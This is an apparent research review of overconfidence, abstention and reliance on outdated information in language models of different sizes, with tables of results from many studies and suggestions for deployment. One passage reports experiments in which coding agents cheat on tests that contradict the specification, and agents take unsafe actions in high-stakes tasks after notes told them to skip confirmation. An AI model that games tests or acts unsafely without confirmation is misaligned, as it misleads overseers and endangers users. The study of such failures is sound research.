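Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions each. They built the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, with rules of logic, so that a model had to reason rather than recall an answer from training. Each model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

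| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) Four of the five models stated 94% or 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. As in the *Blind Spots* example, similar confidence leaves the weaker models with larger gaps. The difference between any two gaps splits into two parts:

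difference in gaps = (confidence of weaker − confidence of stronger) + (accuracy of stronger − accuracy of weaker)

For GPT-3.5 and o1, this gives (94 − 95) + (73 − 35) = 37 points. The difference in accuracy contributes 38 points and the difference in confidence contributes −1, so GPT-3.5 was no more confident than o1. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 35% was below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests a systematic bias, such as favouring one of the two answers. A model that guessed at random with the same confidence would have had a gap of 44 points between its confidence and accuracy.

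Only the two Llama models here have published sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model was almost as accurate as the 8-billion one but stated 8 points more confidence, which accounts for most of the 10-point difference in their gaps between confidence and accuracy. That supports the premise that smaller models are more overconfident, though the two models come from different releases. But Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-4o's accuracy with a smaller gap, so a small model isn't necessarily more overconfident.

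People answered a subset of the same questions with 66% accuracy and 70% average confidence, a gap of only 4 points. The difficulty of the questions therefore doesn't by itself explain the models' much larger gaps.

A different measure shows the same pattern. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. It treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) measured ECE for nine models on three sets of factual questions. The models first answered without options, then chose from the correct answer and three wrong ones.

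If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. Chhikara doesn't make this calculation, but it is revealing for SimpleQA, the hardest set:

| Model | Free answers: accuracy + ECE | With choices: accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 + 81 = 86% | 44 + 36 = 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13 + 76 = 89% | 56 + 24 = 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 + 75 = 83% | 47 + 32 = 79% |
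| GPT-4o | 35 + 45 = 80% | 73 + 4 = 77% |

Estimated confidence stays between 77% and 89%, while accuracy ranges from 5% to 73%. Adding answer choices greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), but confidence seems to have changed little, and most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. Chhikara concludes that scale mainly improves a model's ability to judge its own certainty, but these averages fit a simpler explanation, in which larger models get more answers right and state about the same confidence.

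The prompt may have contributed to this sameness. Its worked examples gave confidence scores of 81, 87 and 91 for three plain facts, and a model of any size could have copied that range.

Studies that measure confidence by wording instead of percentages have the same problem. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), the overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. It was 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, 39% for the 70B version and 15% for GPT-4o. But the Llama models were about equally accurate whether they worded an answer strongly or weakly, so their overconfidence rates are close to their overall error rates. The 10-point difference therefore mostly reflects the larger model's higher accuracy. In an earlier test in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), models chose from a fixed set of certainty phrases, and GPT-4o was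 consistently better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini.

### How difficulty can look like a size effect

Psychologists first described the hard-easy effect in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found it in language models too. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the gap depended heavily on the set. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

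The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model follows one rule:

stated confidence = 60% + ¼ × accuracy

A small model that gets 40% of a test right would state 70% confidence, a gap of 30 points. A large model that gets 80% right would state 80% confidence, leaving no gap. On a harder test where the large model also got 40% right, its gap would be 30 points too. Both models state the same confidence when they are equally accurate, but the small one would appear more overconfident if they were given the same test.

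This casts doubt on Michael and colleagues' explanation of the exception, which is that Llama 3.1 8B wasn't underconfident on the easy sets because it has few parameters. They may be right, but those sets could also have been harder for it than for the other models.

The LifeEval test was designed to vary only difficulty. Given a person's sex and minimum age, a model predicts the person's age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the true probability for any prediction. On average, the models gave a probability of 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

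LifeEval is especially useful for comparing model sizes because nearly all the models were about equally accurate. The best possible score was 56.8%, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. Differences in the gap between their confidence and accuracy therefore come almost entirely from how confident they said they were.

| Model | Stated confidence | True probability | Gap | Hard-easy slope |
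|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | +11.5 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | +9.8 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | −0.4 | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | +26.8 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 | 0.33 |

The slope measures how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope near 1 means stated confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder, as with Haiku 3 and both Llama models.

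In the Llama pair, which is the cleanest comparison, the 70B model was more overconfident than the 8B one. In the Google and Anthropic pairs, the smaller model was much more overconfident. But Michael and colleagues classed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 as reasoning models and their smaller counterparts as chat models, and Haiku 3 is also much older than Sonnet 4. Across all 11 models, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. Reasoning, training and release date could each explain the difference between the larger and smaller models as well as size could.

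Chhikara's figures allow a rough check on how much of an apparent size effect is due to question difficulty. The table below uses the multiple-choice results to compare each pair of models, first on the same questions and then on different sets where the two had similar accuracy. FaVIQ is a set of moderately hard factual questions.

| Comparison | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference in ECE |
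|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, both on SimpleQA | 44% right, ECE 36 | 56% right, ECE 24 | 12 points |
| 8B on FaVIQ, 70B on SimpleQA | 59% right, ECE 28 | 56% right, ECE 24 | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, both on SimpleQA | 47% right, ECE 32 | 73% right, ECE 4 | 28 points |
| GPT-4o-mini on FaVIQ, GPT-4o on SimpleQA | 70% right, ECE 16 | 73% right, ECE 4 | 12 points |

When accuracy is roughly matched, the difference falls by more than half in both families, but the smaller models are still somewhat worse calibrated, by 4 and 12 points. The sets may differ in ways other than difficulty, so these figures are only loose estimates of the effect of size itself.

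On easy questions, underconfidence becomes the larger risk. On TriviaQA, the easiest set, giving GPT-4o a list of choices raised its accuracy from 90% to 96% and its ECE from 7.1 to 8.3 points. Chhikara attributes the increase in ECE to inflated confidence, but at least part of the error must be underconfidence, because a model that was 96% accurate and overconfident by 8.3 points would have to state an average confidence of 104%.

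### Deciding whether to take on a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* covers both overconfident estimates and decisions based on them. The researchers first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Overconfidence shrank steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but the researchers saw no trend among the Llama and GPT models.

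Knowing which tasks are hard is a separate skill from giving estimates that are right on average. The researchers measured it as the chance that a model gave a higher estimate to a task it could solve than to one it couldn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. Most models beat 50%. The Claude family showed the clearest improvement in overconfidence, and its more capable models also scored higher on this measure than its weaker ones, but most of them still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

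The next experiment attached money to the estimates. A model received nine offers of work in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. If p is the true chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is:

expected profit = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

A model gains a dollar if it accepts a contract and succeeds, and loses a dollar if it fails, so accepting makes sense when its chance of success is above one half. To keep weaker models from facing harder tasks relative to their ability, the researchers selected tasks so that each model could solve half of those it was offered. A model that put its chance at 70% would expect to gain 40 cents per contract but would break even on average. All the models were still overconfident, so a low success rate relative to other models can't be the only cause.

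More capable models tended to learn more from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly its initial rate and made roughly zero profit. Several of the smaller models got worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones as they gained experience. But Opus 4, from Anthropic's largest tier, did worse than every Sonnet model. The models' decisions were broadly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the losses came mainly from inflated estimates.

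On longer software tasks, where models used tools over many steps, the relation between ability and overconfidence partly reversed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models in that experiment, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better here, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers had switched reasoning off in the first two experiments, so those results may not apply to the newer models as people normally use them.

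### Bets and searches that contradict stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and found that they often don't act on their stated confidence, so measuring a model's stated confidence may not predict how it acts, or the reverse.

They first asked each model for its view of a future event taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed it the odds on that event and asked it to bet some of $100 in line with its beliefs. A bettor with belief p who can buy "yes" at price m should buy when p is above m. If the aim is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which penalises large losses, the best stake is:

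share of money to bet on "yes" = (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

With a fair coin and a price of 25% for heads, this gives (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or a third of the money. Most of the models got this calculation right or nearly right in a practice round with a coin. On real events, no model bet on the side its stated belief implied more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

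A model might reasonably revise its belief after seeing the odds. That would justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the opposite side, because an average of its belief and the price is still on the same side of the price as its original belief. A model might also bet on the wrong side because it picks the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If it thinks "yes" has a 60% chance and the price is 80%, it should bet on "no", even though it thinks "yes" is more likely. The practice round couldn't reveal this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

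In another test, the models could answer a trivia question or call a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. They generally searched more when they were less confident, as they should, but the link was only moderate, and it was absent for some combinations of model and confidence measure. For an agent with old data, this is a bigger concern than the bets, because low confidence helps only if the agent then checks its information.

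Across eight versions of their tests, Pal and colleagues found that models' consistency had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with their task performance and 0.17 with their calibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller open models. When a user challenged their answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were better than the other models at defending the ones they were confident in and revising the rest. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the results give little reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act sensibly.

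This seems to conflict with the contract experiment, in which decisions did follow stated probabilities. The reason may be that the model's estimates in that experiment were in the same conversation as its decisions, whereas Pal and colleagues' search test measured confidence in one conversation and behaviour in another. Pal and colleagues also found that asking a model to state its confidence at the end of an answer made its later behaviour more consistent. Similarly, models in Aggarwal's market study often declined to predict when he had them first judge how predictable the question was.

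### Declining to give a verdict or to act

Stated confidence can be left out altogether by counting how often a model commits. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five models judged 61,514 claims as true or false, or returned no verdict. Llama 3.1 8B withheld a verdict on 10.4% of them and the 70B version on 25.6%. The smaller model therefore committed more often, as the premise predicts. But it was also right more often, at 63.8% against 54.6%. If accuracy refers to the claims on which a model gave a verdict (for GPT-4o it must, since that model scored 73.3% while withholding 43.0% of verdicts), then:

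wrong verdicts per 100 claims = share with a verdict × share of verdicts that are wrong

This gives about 32 errors for the 8B model and 34 for the 70B model, so the smaller model answered more readily without making more errors on these claims. GPT-4o, which committed to an answer least often, made about 15.

Agents need the same restraint when they use tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that makes acting a mistake, so the agent should decline or ask for clarification. The change might be a missing detail, a broken tool or two sources that disagree. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

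Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of the pairs. The table shows two developers' models by tier. The middle column counts only pairs in which the model completed the task it was supposed to do, which separates restraint from ability.

| Model | Pairs passed | Abstained correctly, where it could do the task | Pairs passed, conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 61.8% | 36.7% |
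| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% | 36.7% |

The Gemini pair is some of the best support for the premise. Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have done and Pro completed 90.5%, but Flash correctly abstained on only 43.6% of the tasks it should have declined, compared with 65.4% for Pro. Since the two models were about equally good at the work, low accuracy can't explain the difference in abstention. Anthropic's models also improve from tier to tier, though the higher tiers tested are newer releases too. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model.

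They conclude that abstention is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Their direct evidence comes from pairs made up of a task the model should do and an altered version it should leave alone. On average, models completed 80.6% of the former and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the latter. If the two abilities were unrelated, models would pass both halves of about 47.6% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average of 45.7%. Being able to do a particular task therefore didn't help a model recognise when to leave its altered version alone. Higher tiers could still abstain better overall, but developers can't count on models abstaining better as they become more capable. This didn't happen in OpenAI's series, where GPT-5 passed 49.6% of pairs and its successor GPT-5.1 passed only 40.6%.

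In some categories, the warning sign appeared only during the task. In 74% of the failures in those categories, the agent had already received the sign in a tool's output and proceeded anyway, so most of these failures didn't come from failing to find the problem.

### What carries over to stale data

Web search, the usual remedy for outdated knowledge, can make overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that tools that supply evidence, such as web search, made agents severely overconfident, while tools that check an answer, such as code interpreters, reduced overconfidence. They attribute the difference to noise in the retrieved text. An outdated page is one kind of noise, so an agent could become more confident after reading it. The finding is about types of tool rather than model size, and it gives no reason to expect a larger effect in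 small models.

The conflicting-evidence category in *AgentAbstain* comes closest to testing stale information. In one task, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025. The 17 models averaged 28% in this category, their lowest average in any category. Higher-tier models also had a less consistent lead there. Opus 4.7 led Haiku 4.5 by about ten points overall but by only about one pair in this category, where Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its lead over Flash, by roughly three pairs. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

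Old facts also change the arithmetic of the gap. Let c be a model's stated confidence and a its accuracy on a set of questions when its information is current. Suppose that a share s of the facts then changes and the model doesn't notice, so it gives the same answers with the same confidence. Its accuracy falls to a × (1 − s), and:

gap with stale facts = (c − a) + s × a

The first term is the general overconfidence these studies measured. The second is the extra gap due to staleness, which is larger for the more accurate model.

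In an invented example, a small and a large model both state 90% confidence, but their accuracy on current facts is 60% and 85%, so their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 and 5 percentage points. After 40% of the facts change, accuracy falls to 36% and 51%, and the gaps grow to 54 and 39 points. The small model is still more overconfident, but the difference between the two models has shrunk from 25 points to 15. If every fact had changed, both gaps would be 90 points.

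General overconfidence is therefore a fair guide when only a few facts are out of date, and a poorer one as more of them change. Once most have changed, the comparison depends on how much each model lowers its confidence to allow for possible changes. Larger models detected changes more often in *STALE*, which would favour them, but false dates misled them more in the memory study. We can't predict from a score on ordinary questions which of these will matter more.

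## Why model size could matter

A cause that always favoured either larger or smaller models couldn't explain both the *STALE* results and the effect of false dates. The experiments suggest five possible causes, which would produce different trends with model size. Finding where a trend holds and where it reverses therefore helps to tell them apart.

### Copying text and filtering it

Small models may follow an old value simply because it is in the prompt, where larger ones weigh it against something else. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured a version of this. They gave models a factual prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", with and without a sentence in front of it, and recorded how the sentence changed the score of a wrong answer:

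pull = score of the wrong word with the sentence − its score without the sentence

A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. A false sentence, such as one naming Munich as the capital, raised the wrong word's logit by 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters and by 2.30 in one with 13 billion. If no other logit changed, the wrong word's odds relative to any other word would rise about 16,000-fold in the small model and tenfold in the large one.

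Simple copying showed the opposite trend. When the added text was one random word, such as "Calculator", its pull rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger tendency to repeat whatever is in the prompt, but also a stronger tendency to suppress text that conflicts with what they already know.

The trends fit a power law, where N is the number of parameters:

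pull = a × N^b

The exponent b was −0.33 for false sentences and +0.22 for random words, so doubling the parameters cuts the pull of false sentences by about 20% and raises the pull of random words by about 16%. The exponents had the same signs in a second model family. The rise for random words is less certain, because the right answer's score also grew with size when there was no added text. Larger models may simply produce larger scores, which could explain the rise for random words but not the fall for false sentences.

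The filtering account predicts that larger models rely less on outdated notes when they have a better value to compare with the old one, and that size helps little when they don't. The delegation study fits both predictions. The larger Qwen3 models rejected withdrawn conclusions when a correct note was present and followed them when it was absent. The notes also changed which wrong answers the models chose from the list. Hu and Ramachandran report that with 32 old copies in the prompt, the withdrawn conclusion made up at least 94% of each model's wrong answers.

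The argument has a gap, though, because the models tested by Kukreja and colleagues could have learned Germany's capital in training, while no model can learn next week's meeting room that way. Comparing two notes may rely on a different ability from comparing a note with memory. When a model's own knowledge is out of date, the same filter could also make it reject a true update. *ConflictBank* found that larger models followed contradicting text more often, which is the opposite of what a stronger filter would produce.

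An experimenter could test this account by giving small models equal numbers of old and correct notes in random order. If weak filtering is the cause, the models' choices should depend mostly on the number and position of the notes. If they still favoured the old value, something else would have to be the cause. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's results fit the account so far, since more copies of the old note lowered its accuracy and moving them to the start of the prompt removed the harm.

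### Reading cues that turn out to be false

A date affects only models that use it, improving their performance if it is true and harming it if it is false. If larger models use such cues better, they should do better than small models when the cues are accurate and worse when they are not. The main evidence for this comes from the memory study, where a false later date raised reliance most in the two larger models.

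In the same study, the larger models also made better use of cues about which information to trust. When Hu and Ramachandran marked the current record as authoritative, reliance on a note dated one day later fell by 42 points in the 4B model and 33 in the 8B model, but by only 6 and 0 points in the two smaller ones. In another test, an official-sounding note contradicted the user's first-hand account. Labelling that account as current context reduced the 8B model's reliance on the note to zero.

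Hu and Ramachandran call this explanation plausible but say they haven't isolated it as the cause. Some results don't fit a steady trend with model size. The false date affected the 3B Llama model more than the 8B one, and in *StaleBench* accurate years helped the smaller of two models more. Perhaps moderately large models already read dates well enough that further size would make little difference.

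A direct test would be to write the false dates in a format that the larger model can't interpret. Its extra reliance should then disappear. If it doesn't, the model must have been responding to something else about the note.

### Resisting people but trusting notes

Research on social pressure seems to contradict the date result. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one right and one plausible wrong answer. They kept only questions that a model could answer correctly, then added a statement in favour of the wrong answer. Models switched in 55% of cases when the statement was attributed to an expert, and in 47% when the user claimed to be very sure. Mentioning that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, had almost no effect.

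They separate two reasons why a model might resist. One is how strongly it preferred the truth to begin with:

truth margin = log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of the wrong answer)

The other is how much the statement reduces that margin. The model switches when the reduction is larger than the margin. For instance, a reduction of 4 is enough to make the model switch if the margin is 3, but not if it is 5.

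Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones switched less often, mostly because their margins were larger. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the margin grew by a median of 7.68, while the push shrank by only 1.44. Margins also grew with size in models without that training, but more slowly.

Instruction training sometimes made small models less resistant to pressure. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 models before and after this training and found that it lowered resistance in six, five of which had 4 billion parameters or fewer. When training hurt a model under 7 billion parameters, the rate of switching under the most effective kind of pressure typically rose by 42 points. When it helped, the rate fell by only 9. A small assistant's weakness may therefore come partly from how its developer trained it, which comparing only finished assistants of different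 sizes can't show.

A truth margin is a kind of confidence, and it helped the larger models avoid being misled because the study included only answers they had right. If a remembered answer were outdated, a large margin would make the model less likely to accept a correction from a user who reported real news. Larger models could therefore be harder to correct for the same reason that they are harder to mislead, though De Marez and colleagues didn't test this.

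Notes can have the opposite effect from social pressure. In one experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired ten outdated software tests for correct code and kept notes on how they did it. The notes often recorded a rule such as updating the test whenever it disagreed with code the agent couldn't change. The agents then worked on 348 coding problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass a test only by cheating.

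| Model | Increase in cheating with notes |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 point |

Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. Liang and colleagues conclude that memory increases cheating more in stronger Sonnet and Opus models, but the rate barely changed for Fable 5, the strongest of the five models. Release date may matter more than tier. A newer release within the same tier added 12 points for Sonnet and 26 for Opus, while going from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.7 added only 3.

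The order also changed in another of their experiments. Users had asked agents to stop requesting confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents recorded this in their notes. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Each model used its own notes, so the difference could come from what the models wrote or from how they applied it. Swapping the notes between models would separate these two causes.

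The notes' rule for repairing tests was still right for the original task, but the agents applied it too widely. Because the notes weren't strictly outdated, the experiment is closer to a test of misplaced trust in a useful note.

The two bodies of work can both be right. Hu and Ramachandran point out that a larger model may resist an open challenge from a user and still trust a plausible sign that a note is newer. A note about how to repair tests isn't an open challenge either, since the agent has only its own record of what worked before. However, Fable 5's result means that more capable models don't inevitably trust such notes more.

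### Judgements that don't reach the decision

A model may recognise that a question has no reliable answer and still answer it. Aggarwal found that models that made predictions from market panels were nearly perfect when he asked them about a fair coin. A coin toss is no harder to predict than the market outcomes he used, but its randomness is obvious from the question. In another case, a model's reasoning correctly concluded "yes", but its stated probability was 50%, which didn't reflect that conclusion.

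Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar split in *AbstentionBench*. They had a judging model read the reasoning models' working as well as their final replies. The working contained more expressions of uncertainty, but the final replies were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models recognise internally when a problem can't be solved but don't decline to answer.

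If this is the main cause, improving a model's judgement won't necessarily improve its actions, so there is no reason to expect a simple trend with size. *AbstentionBench* found that scale made almost no difference to whether Llama models declined to answer, which is consistent with this.

*STALE* allows a rougher check. Dividing the share of misleading requests that a model resisted by the share of changed facts it recognised when asked directly gives an idea of how much of its knowledge it used:

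| Models | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B and 27B | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4 | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and pro | 5% | 27% |

In every pair, the larger model used a greater share of its knowledge, which suggests some benefit from size, but no model used most of its knowledge. The smaller models' figures are imprecise because those models resisted so few requests, and the calculation assumes that a model resists only when it also recognises the change.

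This explanation would fail if models judged the situation as badly when asked about it separately as they do when acting on it. It would also be doubtful if asking for the judgement first made no difference. The evidence so far supports the explanation, since Aggarwal's models often declined after he had them assess predictability.

### Speed and missing reasoning

Fast models might make worse decisions because they answer without working through the evidence. If so, reasoning mode would matter more than parameter count, and turning reasoning on should help a small model.

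Model size didn't matter in the delegation study. Hu and Ramachandran ran the 1.7B model on 40 tasks with thinking mode off and on. The prompt contained the correct note and 32 copies of the withdrawn conclusion.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the evidence alone | 64% | 67% |
| Net change with the notes | −15 points | −17 points |

Accuracy with the notes was about 49% without thinking and 50% with it. The intervals around the two net changes overlap almost completely, but the test covers only one model and is too small to rule out a modest benefit from thinking. Thinking mode didn't reduce reliance in the memory study either, but that test gave the models nothing better to follow.

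*AbstentionBench* gives a stronger reason for doubt. It tested two reasoning models that declined to answer less often than their versions without reasoning, even on mathematics and science questions of the kind their extra training covered. Both versions of each model had the same size and original training, so those factors could not explain the difference. Some responses made up information missing from the question.

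The researchers then let one of the models write at most a set number of tokens before answering, with limits ranging from 512 to 4,096. With a longer limit, the model was more accurate on problems with an answer, but it declined unanswerable ones about as often on one set and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort. In the LifeEval results in the previous section, by contrast, reasoning models' confidence followed the true probabilities more closely.

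Whether a model reasons also depends on the prompt, so a comparison can prevent reasoning by accident. A model that Aggarwal trained wrote out reasoning in none of 288 replies under one format and in all 288 under another. A fair test of speed would set how much reasoning models of each size can do, and would include prompts with only the old note and the raw evidence. If models relied on the old note much less when they reasoned more, that would support this explanation. If only larger models did so, that would mean that size and reasoning work together.

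### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up plausible but false answers partly because training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer, and p is the model's chance of being right:

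expected score from answering = p

expected score from declining = 0

Guessing pays even when p is 5%. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering pays only when:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 point gives the same 50% threshold as the contract experiment, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the main existing tests to add such penalties to their scoring, instead of adding more tests for made-up answers.

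The best evidence in *AbstentionBench* comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier stages mostly improved the model's ability to decline to answer. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers, as checked by software, weakened that ability. They suggest the clear-cut reward was responsible, though they didn't train a version with a different reward to confirm this.

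They also found a pattern specific to outdated knowledge. On FreshQA questions whose answers had changed after training, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to decline less often. We would expect this if developers select for right answers and give no credit for caution. But this is a correlation across a small set of models, so it doesn't show that this selection caused the pattern.

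The training reward doesn't depend on model size, so this explanation predicts that small and large models will be about equally willing to answer. It also predicts a larger overconfidence gap in small models, because they are right less often. This fits well with the previous section, where weak and strong models stated similar confidence. Models trained with real penalties for wrong answers should decline to answer more often at every size. If they didn't, the explanation would be in doubt.

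Distillation, where developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, could make smaller models more overconfident. The small model could learn to express the large one's confidence without the knowledge that justified it. *AbstentionBench* tested a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its larger R1 model, and it declined to answer less often than the original Llama. But the model was not small, at 70 billion parameters, and the test measured how often it declined rather than its stated confidence. Its training also taught it to reason, so imitation may not have been the cause. A better test would train the same small model once on a larger model's answers and once on independently checked ones, then compare their stated confidence at equal accuracy.

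De Marez and colleagues warn that training against overconfidence may shrink the truth margin that protects a model from social pressure. They haven't tested this, but if it happens, a model could become better calibrated yet easier to talk out of a correct answer.

### Why behaviour doesn't identify the cause

When the 1.7B model acted on a withdrawn conclusion, it may have copied the last note in its prompt, failed to identify the right note, or identified it but not used it. All three would produce the same choice, and Hu and Ramachandran could not look for clues in the model's reasoning because it returned only an action name.

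Changing one feature of a prompt shows whether the model responds to that feature, but not which internal process produces the response or whether a larger model uses the same one. These studies also didn't isolate the effect of parameter count. A model's written reasoning wouldn't reliably identify the process either, since it may not match what determined the answer.

De Marez and colleagues get somewhat closer to an explanation by measuring probabilities. In a simulation, removing the average differences in margin and push between models with and without instruction training eliminated about 80% of the interaction between size and training. This narrows down the behaviour to be explained, but margin and push are still properties of the output.

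To find the cause, researchers would need to change something inside the models. For example, they could locate the components that copy text from the prompt, switch them off in a small and a large model, and see whether both rely less on old notes. Kukreja and colleagues leave this kind of analysis to future work. Until someone does it, the cases in the table support the proposed causes only indirectly. Several causes may also operate at once.

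| Proposed cause | Predicted trend with size | Supporting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Small models filter prompt text less | Reliance on old values falls with size if a better value is available | False sentences in Kukreja and colleagues; withdrawn conclusions beside a correct note |
| Larger models read cues better | Larger models do better with true cues and worse with false ones | Falsely dated notes; current records marked as authoritative |
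| Decisions don't use existing judgements | No simple trend | Coin and market questions in Aggarwal; uncertain working with definite answers in *AbstentionBench* |
| Fast models skip reasoning | Depends on reasoning mode more than size | Better calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval; the delegation study's test found no benefit |
| Training rewards guessing | Similar willingness to answer at all sizes, but larger overconfidence gaps in small models | Last training stage of Tülu 3; similar stated confidence despite unequal accuracy |

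## Deploying a small model where its data may be stale

A deployer can reduce the damage from outdated information without knowing why a model relies on it. Researchers have tested changes to what the model sees, what it does before deciding, and how it is trained. In many of these tests, the experimenter knew which information was out of date. A deployed system has to work that out, so these changes will often help it less than they did in the tests.

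### Showing dates or removing the old value

In the memory study, Hu and Ramachandran presented the same conflict to the four Qwen3 models in three ways. They left the old and current values unmarked, added the source and date of each, or removed the old value before prompting the model.

| Model | Unmarked | Source and date shown | Old value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
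| 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

When the two values were unmarked, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Picking a value at random would have scored 50%. Showing sources and dates added 53 and 54 points for the two larger models but only 30 and 28 for the two smaller ones, though the exact gains are uncertain because the intervals are wide (11 to 46 points for the 1.7B model). Removing the old value brought every model's score to at least 95%. Deployers of very small models have more reason to remove outdated values first, while a 4B or 8B model can often pick the current value itself if the dates are included.

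The dates have to be true, because a false later date misled the 8B model more than any other model. A memory store should therefore keep the date when someone recorded the fact, even if software later reformats the note. It should also keep the label that marks the text as a note. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it increased reliance on the old value.

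### Finding the old value automatically

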